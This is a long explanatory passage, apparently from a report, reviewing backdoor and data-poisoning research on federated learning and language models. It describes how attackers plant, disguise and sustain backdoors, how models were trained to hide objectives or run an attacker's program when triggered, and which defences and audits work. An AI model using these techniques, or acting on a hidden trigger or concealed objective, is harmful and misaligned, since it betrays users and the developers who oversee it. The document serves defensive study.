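The image experiment divided 50,000 pictures among 100 contributors, ten of whom took part in each round. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. An unaltered photograph can trigger such a backdoor because the trigger is already in the scene. The other experiment trained a next-word model on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users in each round. The attacker chose the beginning of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and the word the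 model should suggest next.

In both experiments, one malicious update in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without hurting accuracy on ordinary inputs. Poisoning the data alone did not plant a backdoor in a single round. It worked better when attackers could take part repeatedly, but it needed many more attackers than replacement did. For the image model, replacement by 1% of the contributors worked as well as data poisoning by 20%. For the word model, replacement by 8 of about 80,000 contributors was enough for an average success rate of 50%. The paper gives two different figures for how many contributors data poisoning would have needed, 400 in one place and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.

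For each image backdoor, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photographs, so the results show little about how it would classify a green car photographed in a different setting. They do support the main finding that one contributor could control the model's answers to inputs the contributor chose.

Wang and colleagues describe work by Sun and others showing that a simple defense, norm clipping with a little added noise, largely stops replacement. If the clipping limit is 1, an update of size 100 shrinks to 1 and moves the average by 0.01, like anyone else's. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still calls replacement highly effective, but less realistic because it assumes a stronger attacker. Many later attacks therefore use updates of ordinary size and try to make their effects last.

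### Why backdoors fade

Training usually continues after the attacker has left, and honest contributors' updates can remove the backdoor without anybody knowing it was there. Suppose the backdoor depends on the attacker having raised one parameter from 0.2 to 0.5. If the model performs best on honest contributors' data with the parameter at 0.2, their updates will push it back. If the parameter hardly affects performance on their data, it may stay at 0.5 for a long time.

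Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor planted early in training disappeared quickly, because the honest updates were still large, while one planted near the end lasted much longer. The green-car backdoor faded sooner than the striped-wall one, possibly because green cars looked more like the honest contributors' pictures. In the word model, 94% of the parameters belonged to individual words, and contributors changed only those for words in their own posts. A backdoor with a rare trigger sentence therefore survived well.

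### Inputs that honest data never corrects

In their attack, Wang and colleagues gave false labels to examples that an ordinary model would classify correctly but that almost never appear in the contributors' data. In one test, they labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In others, they labelled the digit 7, as Swedish priests once wrote it in church records, as a 1, and favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Honest contributors had few if any such examples, so their training did little to correct the model's mistakes.

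The attacks worked when 0.5% to 1% of users were malicious. Some attackers could only change their data and had to train normally, while others could send any update. The data-only attackers produced a weak backdoor if their dataset contained too few rare examples or only rare examples. The backdoor took longer to appear when malicious contributors took part less often, but it still built up if training went on long enough.

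Wang and colleagues then gave honest contributors some of the rare examples with the correct labels. The attack became weaker as the honest share grew, which supports the explanation that honest training erases backdoors. But the attack was still fairly strong when honest contributors held half of the examples, so a developer can't count on a few honest contributors having these examples to prevent it.

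The same paper has a theorem about how small a change to the model can be and still plant a backdoor. Take one layer of a simple network, and suppose an attacker could already fool the unaltered model by changing each of m chosen inputs by at most ε. Then some change to that layer's weights makes the model give the same wrong answers on the unchanged inputs, with a size of at most

ε · √m / ρ

ρ measures how distinct the layer's internal representations of the examples are. Fewer and more distinctive inputs need a smaller change, which is consistent with choosing rare inputs. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are ordinary and backdoored examples combined. Large training sets will usually violate this condition, so the theorem explains why such attacks are plausible but doesn't prove that a particular system is vulnerable.

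Rare-input backdoors also harm the people whose handwriting or photographs happen to be unusual in the way that triggers the backdoor. The attacker does not need to be present when the model makes the mistake, and most users never see anything wrong.

### Parameters that honest training seldom changes

Neurotoxin applies a similar idea to neglected parameters instead of neglected inputs. Every contributor receives the new model at the start of a round and can compare it with the previous one to see which parameters changed most. In practice, a small number of parameters account for most of the change. The attacker leaves those alone and puts its backdoor in the others, where honest updates are less likely to overwrite it.

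Zhang, Panda and colleagues tested this on a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, with ten devices in each round and norm clipping throughout. One device was malicious in each of 80 rounds, and then the attacker left. The researchers counted the rounds until the attack success rate fell below 50%. In this test, the trigger was the opening of a racist sentence, and they shortened it from three words to one:

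| Length of trigger | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| Two words | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| One word | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |

Neurotoxin helped most when the trigger was a single common word. Such a trigger is hard to keep because honest contributors type the word all the time and keep changing the parameters connected with it. Neurotoxin also helped when only one of the 100 devices in each round was malicious, extending the backdoor's life from 56 rounds to 154. Low levels of noise hurt it more than the ordinary attack, probably because the neglected parameters otherwise change so little. In one test, noise cut the life of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, and that of the ordinary backdoor from 17 to 13.

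Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) later adapted Neurotoxin to image models in *SoK*, a review with new experiments. Their version did worse than a plain attack by a single contributor, though they warn that it may fall short of the carefully tuned original. Neurotoxin can clearly work on text, but an attacker can't assume that it will work on a different model without tuning.

### Splitting the trigger among several contributors

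An attacker who controls several contributors can give each of them part of a trigger. In the original distributed backdoor attack, published in 2020, the trigger was a pattern of four small bars in a corner of the picture. Each of four malicious contributors trained with only one bar, and the attacker later used all four together. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the split version as more successful and stealthier than an attack with a single trigger.

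*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) extended the method to make the backdoor last longer by giving the malicious contributors overlapping combinations of the trigger's parts. Four parts form 14 combinations, excluding the empty one and the complete trigger, so this attack uses 14 malicious contributors. According to Lian and colleagues, the attack success rate after 120 rounds of purely honest training was 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs.

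Lian and colleagues noticed that the split attack in these comparisons also used more malicious contributors than the single-trigger attack, which could explain why splitting seemed to be an advantage. None of the nineteen studies they reviewed had compared a split trigger with a complete one delivered by the same number of attackers, so they ran that comparison themselves, in 875 training runs.

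Most of the advantage came from the extra attackers. Adding them raised the attack success rate in every comparison, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. When both versions were tuned equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points. In a repeat of the original experiment on CIFAR-10, four contributors with one piece of the trigger each had kept 8.5 points more success after 100 honest rounds than a single contributor who attacked once, which matches the original claim. Four contributors with the complete trigger had kept 22.8 points more.

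Splitting the trigger helped in some layouts. When the researchers moved the four bars from one corner of the picture to all four corners, the split attack beat the complete trigger by 16.6 points after 100 honest rounds. It had been 9.6 points behind in the original compact layout. The researchers don't yet know whether the distance between the bars or their position in the picture caused the change.

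The split also makes the model more responsive to individual pieces of the trigger. In models trained on the four pieces, the best single piece typically achieved 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. In 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone had an attack success rate of at least 80%. A developer that tested only for the complete pattern could miss several simpler triggers that work some of the time.

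All of this evidence comes from patterns stuck onto small images, with five repetitions of each setting, and Lian and colleagues ran the corner tests after seeing their main results. The effect of adding attackers is still large and consistent enough to trust for this kind of backdoor. For a developer, the number of identities one attacker can obtain therefore matters more than how the attacker designs the trigger.

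### Making a bad update look ordinary

Colluding contributors can also split a malicious update into smaller ones that add up to the same total, as in the attacks Lian and colleagues describe. Four contributors who send 25 each have the same effect on the sum as one who sends 100, but each stands out less.

A single attacker can include inconspicuousness in its training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this by changing the loss:

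loss = α · L_task + (1 − α) · L_anomaly

L_task is low when the model does well on both ordinary inputs and the backdoor. L_anomaly is low when the update looks normal to the detector the attacker expects, for instance because the new model stays close to the old one. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. At α = 1 the attacker ignores the detector. Lowering α makes the update less suspicious but may weaken the backdoor. Wang and colleagues used a stricter version, in which the attacker repeatedly pulls its model back within a fixed distance of the current one during training.

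Both methods start with a backdoor and then try to disguise it, but Zhang, Gong and Reiter choose one that needs little disguise. In every round, their attacker searches for a small pattern of pixels that already pushes the current model towards the answer the attacker wants. The attacker adds this pattern to some of its pictures, labels those pictures with that answer, and trains normally. The model's loss on the altered pictures is already low, so the attacker's unaltered examples determine most of the update.

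With 5% of contributors malicious, this attack did better than three earlier data-poisoning attacks against nine defences on four image datasets. It shows that a backdoor and honest training don't always pull the model in different directions, although many defences assume they do.

It is unclear how much such an attack plants, because if the pattern already fools the model, an attacker could use it on the finished model without poisoning anything. Bagdasaryan and colleagues raised this objection to all backdoors that require someone to alter the picture. Poisoning still helps the attacker if it makes the pattern more reliable and keeps it working as the model changes. But the method depends on seeing each new model and adjusting the pattern to it, which someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't do.

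### How much can poisoned data alone achieve?

An attacker restricted to poisoned data can't send whatever numbers it likes, because the training program computes the update. A model with a single parameter w shows how much this matters. The model predicts w·x from an input x, and its loss is the squared error (wx − y)², where y is the label. The gradient is

2x(wx − y)

With w = 0.5 and x = 1, a label of −49.5 gives a gradient of 100. If the attacker can write any label, poisoned data can reproduce any malicious gradient in this model. But if the program accepts only inputs and labels between 0 and 1, the gradient lies between −1 and 1. The attacker can still push the parameter in the desired direction, but this takes many small pushes, which honest contributors may undo in the meantime.

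Neural networks are harder to analyse. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255, while the network may have millions of parameters, so most conceivable gradients don't correspond to any picture. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) used gradient inversion to search for pictures whose gradients would be close to a malicious one. In a privacy attack, the picture that produced the gradient certainly exists, but here there might be no such picture, in which case the attacker has to settle for an approximation.

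To make the comparison fair, the researchers let both attackers know the current parameters, have some similar data of their own, and act at every training step. One could send any gradient, while the other could send only valid labeled pictures. Both were trying to ruin the model, not plant a backdoor.

When 1% of each batch was malicious and the aggregator simply averaged the gradients, arbitrary gradients cut accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Poisoned pictures could do comparable damage under plain gradient descent. The most effective kind of picture made training break down in three runs out of four, but two other kinds slowed it only slightly.

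The poisoned pictures did not ruin the model when the developer used Adam, a common training method that rescales each step. With 20% of the batch poisoned, the network's best accuracy fell only from 67.1% to between 61% and 63%, though it needed up to 34 passes through the data, instead of four, to reach its best accuracy. Arbitrary gradients making up 1% of the batch still reduced accuracy to chance under Adam. The pictures also did less damage when they had to closely resemble real ones.

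Poisoned data can therefore imitate some malicious updates well enough to be dangerous, but it is generally the weaker method. Bouaziz and colleagues call their assumptions impractical for now, since few attackers can design new data at every step. But their results with Adam shouldn't reassure a developer worried about backdoors. Ruining a model requires overpowering all the honest training, whereas a rare-input backdoor only has to change the model's answers to inputs that the honest data barely covers.

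### Would it help to force contributors to train honestly?

A developer could require contributors to run an approved training program that they can't alter, for instance inside a secure enclave. This would stop model replacement, since the program would never multiply an update by 100. It would also stop Neurotoxin and the methods that add a detector to the loss, because they change the training procedure.

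This could make an attack much harder. In the image experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, data poisoning needed 20% of contributors to match what replacement did with 1%. Some attacks that rely mainly on poisoned data would also become harder. On CIFAR-10, Lian and colleagues let malicious contributors train for six passes through their data, while honest ones did two. An approved program could prevent those extra passes. In some of their smaller networks, the split trigger often failed to work with only two passes.

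Even if contributors were forced to run the training program correctly, it would still accept whatever data they gave it. The data-only attacks by Wang and colleagues and by Zhang, Gong and Reiter both used standard training. Zhang, Gong and Reiter consider data poisoning the main threat to federated learning, partly because secure hardware makes other attacks harder. Forcing correct training also wouldn't help an honest contributor whose data had been poisoned, because that contributor would already be running the program correctly. In the road-sign example, the car company could confirm that its software was trained correctly, but the software would still have learned from the sticker.

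## How much poison is enough?

A developer can measure the poison in a training set as a share or as a count. Fifty poisoned examples make up 5% of a set of 1,000 but 0.05% of a set of 100,000. Collecting more clean data will protect the model if a backdoor's success depends on the share of poisoned examples. It does little good if success depends on the count, and every new source gives an attacker another chance to supply the fifty.

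Earlier research on large language models mostly assumed that an attack's success depends on the share of the training text that is poisoned, and often assumed the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, which an outsider would struggle to plant.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute. They studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over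 20 times as much text as the smallest.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and trained each configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

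They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σᵢ log pᵢ )

Here T is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

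The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its training text was more than twenty times smaller.

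A plausible explanation is that a larger dataset usually means more training steps, while the number of examples in each step can stay the same. A poisoned document then makes up the same fraction of its training step in a long run as in a short one. The extra clean steps could still erase what the model learned from the poison, but ordinary text rarely contains the trigger and so does little to correct it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution.

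The researchers repeated the test on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. But the model needed more of them when many were put in the same training step. The researchers suspect that the model must train on poisoned data for a certain number of successive steps, which would matter a great deal in federated learning, where the steps happen on different machines.

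### Fewer examples can be enough in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that adapts a pretrained model to a task, and most federated training of language models is of this kind. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how much poison the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

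attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, a 70% success rate requires about 23 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 27 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune online, the German backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The step size mattered much more than the dataset size. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the largest step size and 90 at the smallest. When a company fine-tunes a model centrally, it chooses the step size, but in federated learning a malicious contributor can choose its own.

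### Do larger models and worse behaviour change the number?

Souly and colleagues tested only fairly simple behaviours, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They left open whether more complex backdoors need more poison, and whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In their tests, 100 corrective examples cut the German backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But those examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, and a developer who didn't know what the attacker had planted wouldn't know which examples to write. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a gibberish backdoor doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

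Later experiments support the importance of the number of poisoned examples, but the number needed varies a lot. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 when fine-tuning Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors that made agents, which are models that can use software tools, secretly call a tool. In 161 fine-tuning runs on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

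Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the backdoor made Qwen3-8B answer in German when a prompt began with the user name Michael. With 30,000 training examples, it worked most often, 58.7% of the time, when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and never when all of them were. The model seems to have needed examples with other names to learn that Michael was special. SilentCall likewise reports that clean data keeps the backdoor tied to its trigger. In federated learning, honest contributors might unknowingly help an attacker by supplying this clean data.

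In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained Qwen3 models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to operate a computer from the command line. Certain file paths in a user's request triggered the backdoor, which made the agent download and run an attacker's program. After the clean training, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 600-million-parameter model.

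A prompt counted as a success if the agent misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate per attempt could therefore have been as low as about 8%, since 1 − 0.92³² is roughly 0.93. Even that rate is alarming in an agent that handles thousands of requests.

With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the success rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. A single run with 2,500 poisoned documents produced a rate of 1.4%, while 200 times as many produced 20%. So this harmful behaviour got much weaker with less poison, and a few hundred documents may not be enough to make it reliable. However, all the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the effect depended on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data.

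It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that made models prefer one named thing over another, without a trigger. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. However, learning a preference is different from learning a triggered command, and all of these models were far smaller than frontier models.

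### What changes when contributors send updates

In the simplest kind of federated learning, the number of poisoned examples matters just as it does in ordinary training. Suppose each contributor computes one gradient and the aggregator weights it by the contributor's number of examples. Contributor k, with nₖ of the n total examples, has a weight of nₖ/n, and each of its examples has a 1/nₖ share in its gradient. Each example therefore counts for 1/n of the total, as it would if all the data were in one place. If 250 of a company's 5,000 documents were poisoned, those 250 would have the same influence as if an attacker had slipped them into a central dataset.

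Federated averaging matches central training less closely, because averaging many-step updates only approximates training on the pooled data. Adding contributors to a round reduces the poison's share of the average, whereas enlarging a central dataset can lead to more steps of the same size.

Adding up a contributor's weight in the average over all the rounds it joins gives a rough way to compare contributors. In a network of 10 million phones, with 5,000 chosen for each of 10,000 rounds, one phone takes part about five times. Its weight is 1/5,000 each time, for a total of 0.001. In a run of 500 rounds with five companies, each company has a weight of 1/5 in every round, for a total of 100. An attacker would need about 100,000 phones, or 1% of the network, to match one company. The calculation leaves out how much of the poison's effect honest training erases between rounds, which makes the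 attack even harder when the attacker's phones take part only occasionally.

Repetition helps the attacker. In the Llama fine-tuning by Souly and colleagues, the model saw each example once. In federated training, a contributor typically trains on the same data each time the aggregator chooses that contributor, so it could train on the same 50 poisoned examples hundreds of times. A large contributor might then need fewer poisoned examples than the experiments on centralised training suggest, or averaging might cancel the advantage. Testing this would require varying the number and the share of poisoned examples separately in federated training.

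### Poisoned data spread among honest contributors

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) varied the share of poisoned training data. They fine-tuned two language models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Llama 2, to answer trivia questions. Ten honest contributors trained for 100 rounds, but some of their data came from sources that an attacker had poisoned. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a meaningless string of letters.

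When 10% of the examples were poisoned and spread evenly among the ten, the attack success rate was between 92.8% and 99.5%, depending on the model, dataset and trigger. Poisoning 2% of the examples was enough to push the rate above 70%, and it levelled off near 95% once more than 6% were poisoned.

The results were quite different when only some contributors had poisoned data. When 10% of each affected contributor's examples were poisoned, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time if one contributor in ten was affected, and more than 60% of the time if four in ten were.

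Zhao and colleagues explain this by treating the backdoor as a signal. They split the update of an affected contributor k into three parts:

Δₖ ≈ (1 − λ) · Δₖ(task) + λ · Δₖ(backdoor) + noise

λ is the part of the update that comes from poisoned data. If λ is 0.1 and one contributor in ten is affected, the backdoor makes up 0.01 of the average, and with four affected it makes up 0.04. The backdoor parts all point in nearly the same direction, so they add up, while differences between the contributors' other data partly cancel out.

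The researchers then divided the squared length of the average update along the backdoor direction by the squared length of the rest. If the two lengths were 3 and 10, the ratio would be 0.09. The measured ratio rose quickly early in training and then fell, because once the model had learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples produced low loss and small gradients. A developer can't use this ratio to catch an attack, since calculating it requires knowing which contributors are affected. But the pattern suggests that poisoned updates are most distinctive early in training, so a developer who starts checking later may find nothing unusual.

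The result for one contributor in ten is somewhat reassuring, but that contributor trained honestly. A malicious one could have changed its step size or enlarged its update. The main experiments also gave all ten contributors similar data, which real companies don't have.

### How many contributors could an attacker control?

Many studies of federated learning have assumed that an attacker controls a fifth or even half of the contributors. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that this was absurd for phones. Google's Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have needed 250 million devices to control 25% of them. The paper proposed more realistic limits of 0.1% of contributors for an attacker who only poisons data, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and sends made-up updates.

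Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. They argue that such a team could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. This is a good argument about criminals who want money, but a weaker one about a government or a competitor that wants one particular change in a model.

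They then tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, at these limits and with plain averaging:

| Task | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% send made-up updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives different losses for the handwriting test, about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for made-up updates. With norm clipping, the loss was below one point in most tests, even when 1% of contributors were compromised.

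Much of this resistance comes from choosing contributors at random. The handwriting test had 34,000 contributors and chose 50 for each round. If 0.01% are compromised, a round has about a 0.5% chance of including one, so about 2 or 3 of the 500 rounds will include one.

The figures for plain averaging look better than they should because Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. They report that one enormous fabricated update stops all further learning, so the 73.4% may describe a model that was later ruined. A developer who tests every version could go back to the best one, but this wouldn't work against a backdoor because the tests don't show which version is the last clean one.

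The general finding is still convincing, and research on language models points the same way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, as the poisoned share ε increased. It followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. They prove that a would normally be 2 in a smooth mathematical model trained to its optimum, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. In the models they trained, a wasn't a whole number, but the damage still shrank as the poisoned share did. A larger share of clean data therefore offers real protection against a general loss of quality.

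### Why backdoors may need fewer contributors

The rare-input attacks showed that a backdoor doesn't have to outweigh all the honest training, whereas an attack on overall accuracy does. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix, writing that changing labels alone can plant a backdoor even in systems with state-of-the-art defences. The same method had no effect on overall accuracy in their tests.

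An earlier result fits within their own limit for made-up updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 8 attackers among about 80,000 contributors, or 0.01%, to replace the word model, and reached an average success rate of 50%. That system did not use norm clipping, a defense that largely stops model replacement.

In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) challenged the claim of robustness more directly, arguing that an average over all contributors can hide serious harm to a few of them. In many systems, each contributor adjusts the shared model to its own data, which may remove a backdoor from some contributors' versions but not from others.

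Their attacker first trains a complete backdoored model, X, and gives it to all the compromised contributors. In every round, each of them sends an update of

ψ · (X − w)

where w is the current model and ψ is a random number between 0 and 1 that makes the updates less alike. All these updates point towards the same model, while honest updates point in many directions if the data is heterogeneous.

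Suppose 1,000 honest contributors send updates of length 1 in unrelated directions every round, and 5 attackers send updates of length 1 in the same direction. After 100 rounds, the honest updates add up to a length of about √100,000, or 316, because they mostly cancel out. The malicious updates add up to 500. In practice, honest updates share some direction and will pull the model back if it gets worse at their task, so this example exaggerates the attackers' advantage. But it shows why Lai and colleagues found that attackers needed fewer contributors when the honest data was more varied.

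With 0.5% of contributors compromised, the attack planted a backdoor in the models of 15% of honest contributors, with a success rate above 70%, even under aggregation methods designed to resist attacks. Contributors whose data resembled the attackers' were at greater risk. Reporting only the average across all contributors could make the problem look minor.

But 0.5% is 50 times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for attackers who control devices. That share would be 5 million phones in a network the size of Gboard's, but only five clinics in a network of 1,000. The experiment is therefore much more worrying for medium-sized networks than for the largest ones. For a huge phone network with norm clipping and 0.01% of devices compromised, the case that backdoors would work is still weak.

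Percentages meant for phones are of little use for a group of five companies, where one dishonest member is 20% of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider made-up updates unlikely in such groups, because the members have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally. They found that poisoned data had no effect on overall accuracy in a simulated group of 50 organisations. They say an intruder would have to stay inside a company's systems for a long time, but this is less true of backdoors, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one round to insert one. An employee who already has access wouldn't need to break in.

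### Has anyone attacked a deployed federated system?

All the federated attacks described here were simulations in which researchers controlled both the attackers and the honest contributors. Shejwalkar and colleagues set out to study production systems, but they used public datasets because companies keep production data private. None of the studies discussed here describes an actual attack on a deployed system.

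Zhao and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT to add a malicious link to its answers whenever a question contained words such as "Firstly". They call this a real case. It shows how poisoned text could get into a collection of chat logs later used for training, but it doesn't show that anybody has poisoned a model this way.

The lack of a documented attack is weak evidence that none has happened. A successful backdoor leaves ordinary test scores unchanged, and with secure aggregation the developer has no individual updates to examine afterwards. A company that found a backdoor might prefer not to announce it.

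## Would reading the data have caught the poison?

A developer that can read all its training data may still end up with a poisoned model. The cost of closed data is therefore only the extra risk, compared with data the developer could have inspected. Suppose an attack would succeed with probability p if nobody looked at the data, and inspection would stop a fraction c of such attacks. Reading the data lowers the risk from p to p(1 − c), so being unable to read it costs

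p − p(1 − c) = p·c

Closing the data accounts for all of the risk if inspection would have caught every attack, and for very little of it if inspection would have caught only 5%. Researchers have measured detection rates near both ends of that range, depending on the poison. The other factor, p, may also be higher for closed data, because attackers have more reason to try when nobody can inspect the data.

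### Filtering before training, investigating afterwards

A developer with readable data can run filters to remove suspicious examples before training. But the developer has to recognise poison without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do.

After training, the developer can search the stored data for the cause of odd behaviour. If a medical model keeps recommending one clinic, a search for the clinic's name might turn up 40 examples, all from the same supplier. The developer can then remove everything that supplier sent and train again. This is much easier than filtering because the investigators know what they are looking for, but it can't start until someone has noticed a problem.

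*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested how well investigators can find a planted goal. One group trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, tried to find it by testing the model's behaviour, examining its internals and analysing its training data. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams succeeded but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed.

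This is good evidence that data helps, but it doesn't show how much. The team that failed also lacked the model's parameters. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that tools for examining a model's internals could recover the objective too. One failed team is also a very small sample. A developer using federated learning would have the parameters but not the data, a combination that none of the teams had.

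### What can a filter catch?

Lamerton and Roger also ran an experiment of their own. They trained models to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit one particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. They call this a secret loyalty, meaning that the model covertly advances somebody's interests. They then took 100 random conversations from the training data and had another AI model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5:

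| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The counts are tiny, and the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of the roughly 12 poisoned conversations expected in the first sample. But a developer needs only one conversation that urges violence on a politician's behalf to start an investigation. Testers who questioned the finished models found nothing unless they already knew which politician to ask about.

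Some poison may be easier to detect from its effect on training than from its wording. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate a separate gradient for each example, using only the layer that turns the model's internal representation into a choice of next token. They split this gradient into independent directions and measure how evenly the strongest 16 share its strength:

H = −(1 / log k) · Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

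Here k is the number of directions and pⱼ is the share of the strength in direction j. H is 0 when one direction has all the strength and 1 when every direction has an equal share. With four directions and shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, H is about 0.12. Poisoned examples tended to score high. The researchers attribute this to the model having to learn both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's output from each such example, which pulls the parameters in more directions. Their filter looks for a gap between the low and high scores and removes every example above it.

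The filter was tested on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. A tenth of the examples were poisoned, and the filter found all of them in all 16 combinations. The attack success rate fell to zero, from between 50% and 99.5% without a filter. The filter also found all the poison when poisoned examples made up anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data, and when an attacker who knew the method padded the examples with ordinary text.

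The filter also removed some clean examples. The researchers report an F1 score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of removed examples that really were poisoned. If the filter finds all the poison and P is the second share, then

F1 = 2P / (1 + P)

The filter's F1 was above 97% on three datasets, so almost everything it removed was poison. On the fourth, WebQA, F1 was between 70% and 73%, so over 40% of the removed examples were clean. On data with no poison, the filter kept 97% of the examples on average and 89% on WebQA. A developer with plenty of data could accept that loss, but a hospital network might not if the removed examples came from patients with rare diseases.

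These results come from fairly obvious backdoors. Every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link, so a developer could probably have found the poison by searching for repeated links. Zhao and colleagues tested the method only in fine-tuning. It also requires access to the data itself, so an aggregator can't apply it to an ordinary update, which combines the gradients of many examples. A contributor could filter its own records this way, but that helps only if the contributor is honest.

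### Nobody reads a web-sized dataset

Filters do most of the reading even when the data is open. The largest model in the 250-document experiment trained on 260 billion tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 6,500 working years to read that much text. People can check samples, but the chance that m random documents include at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − q)^m

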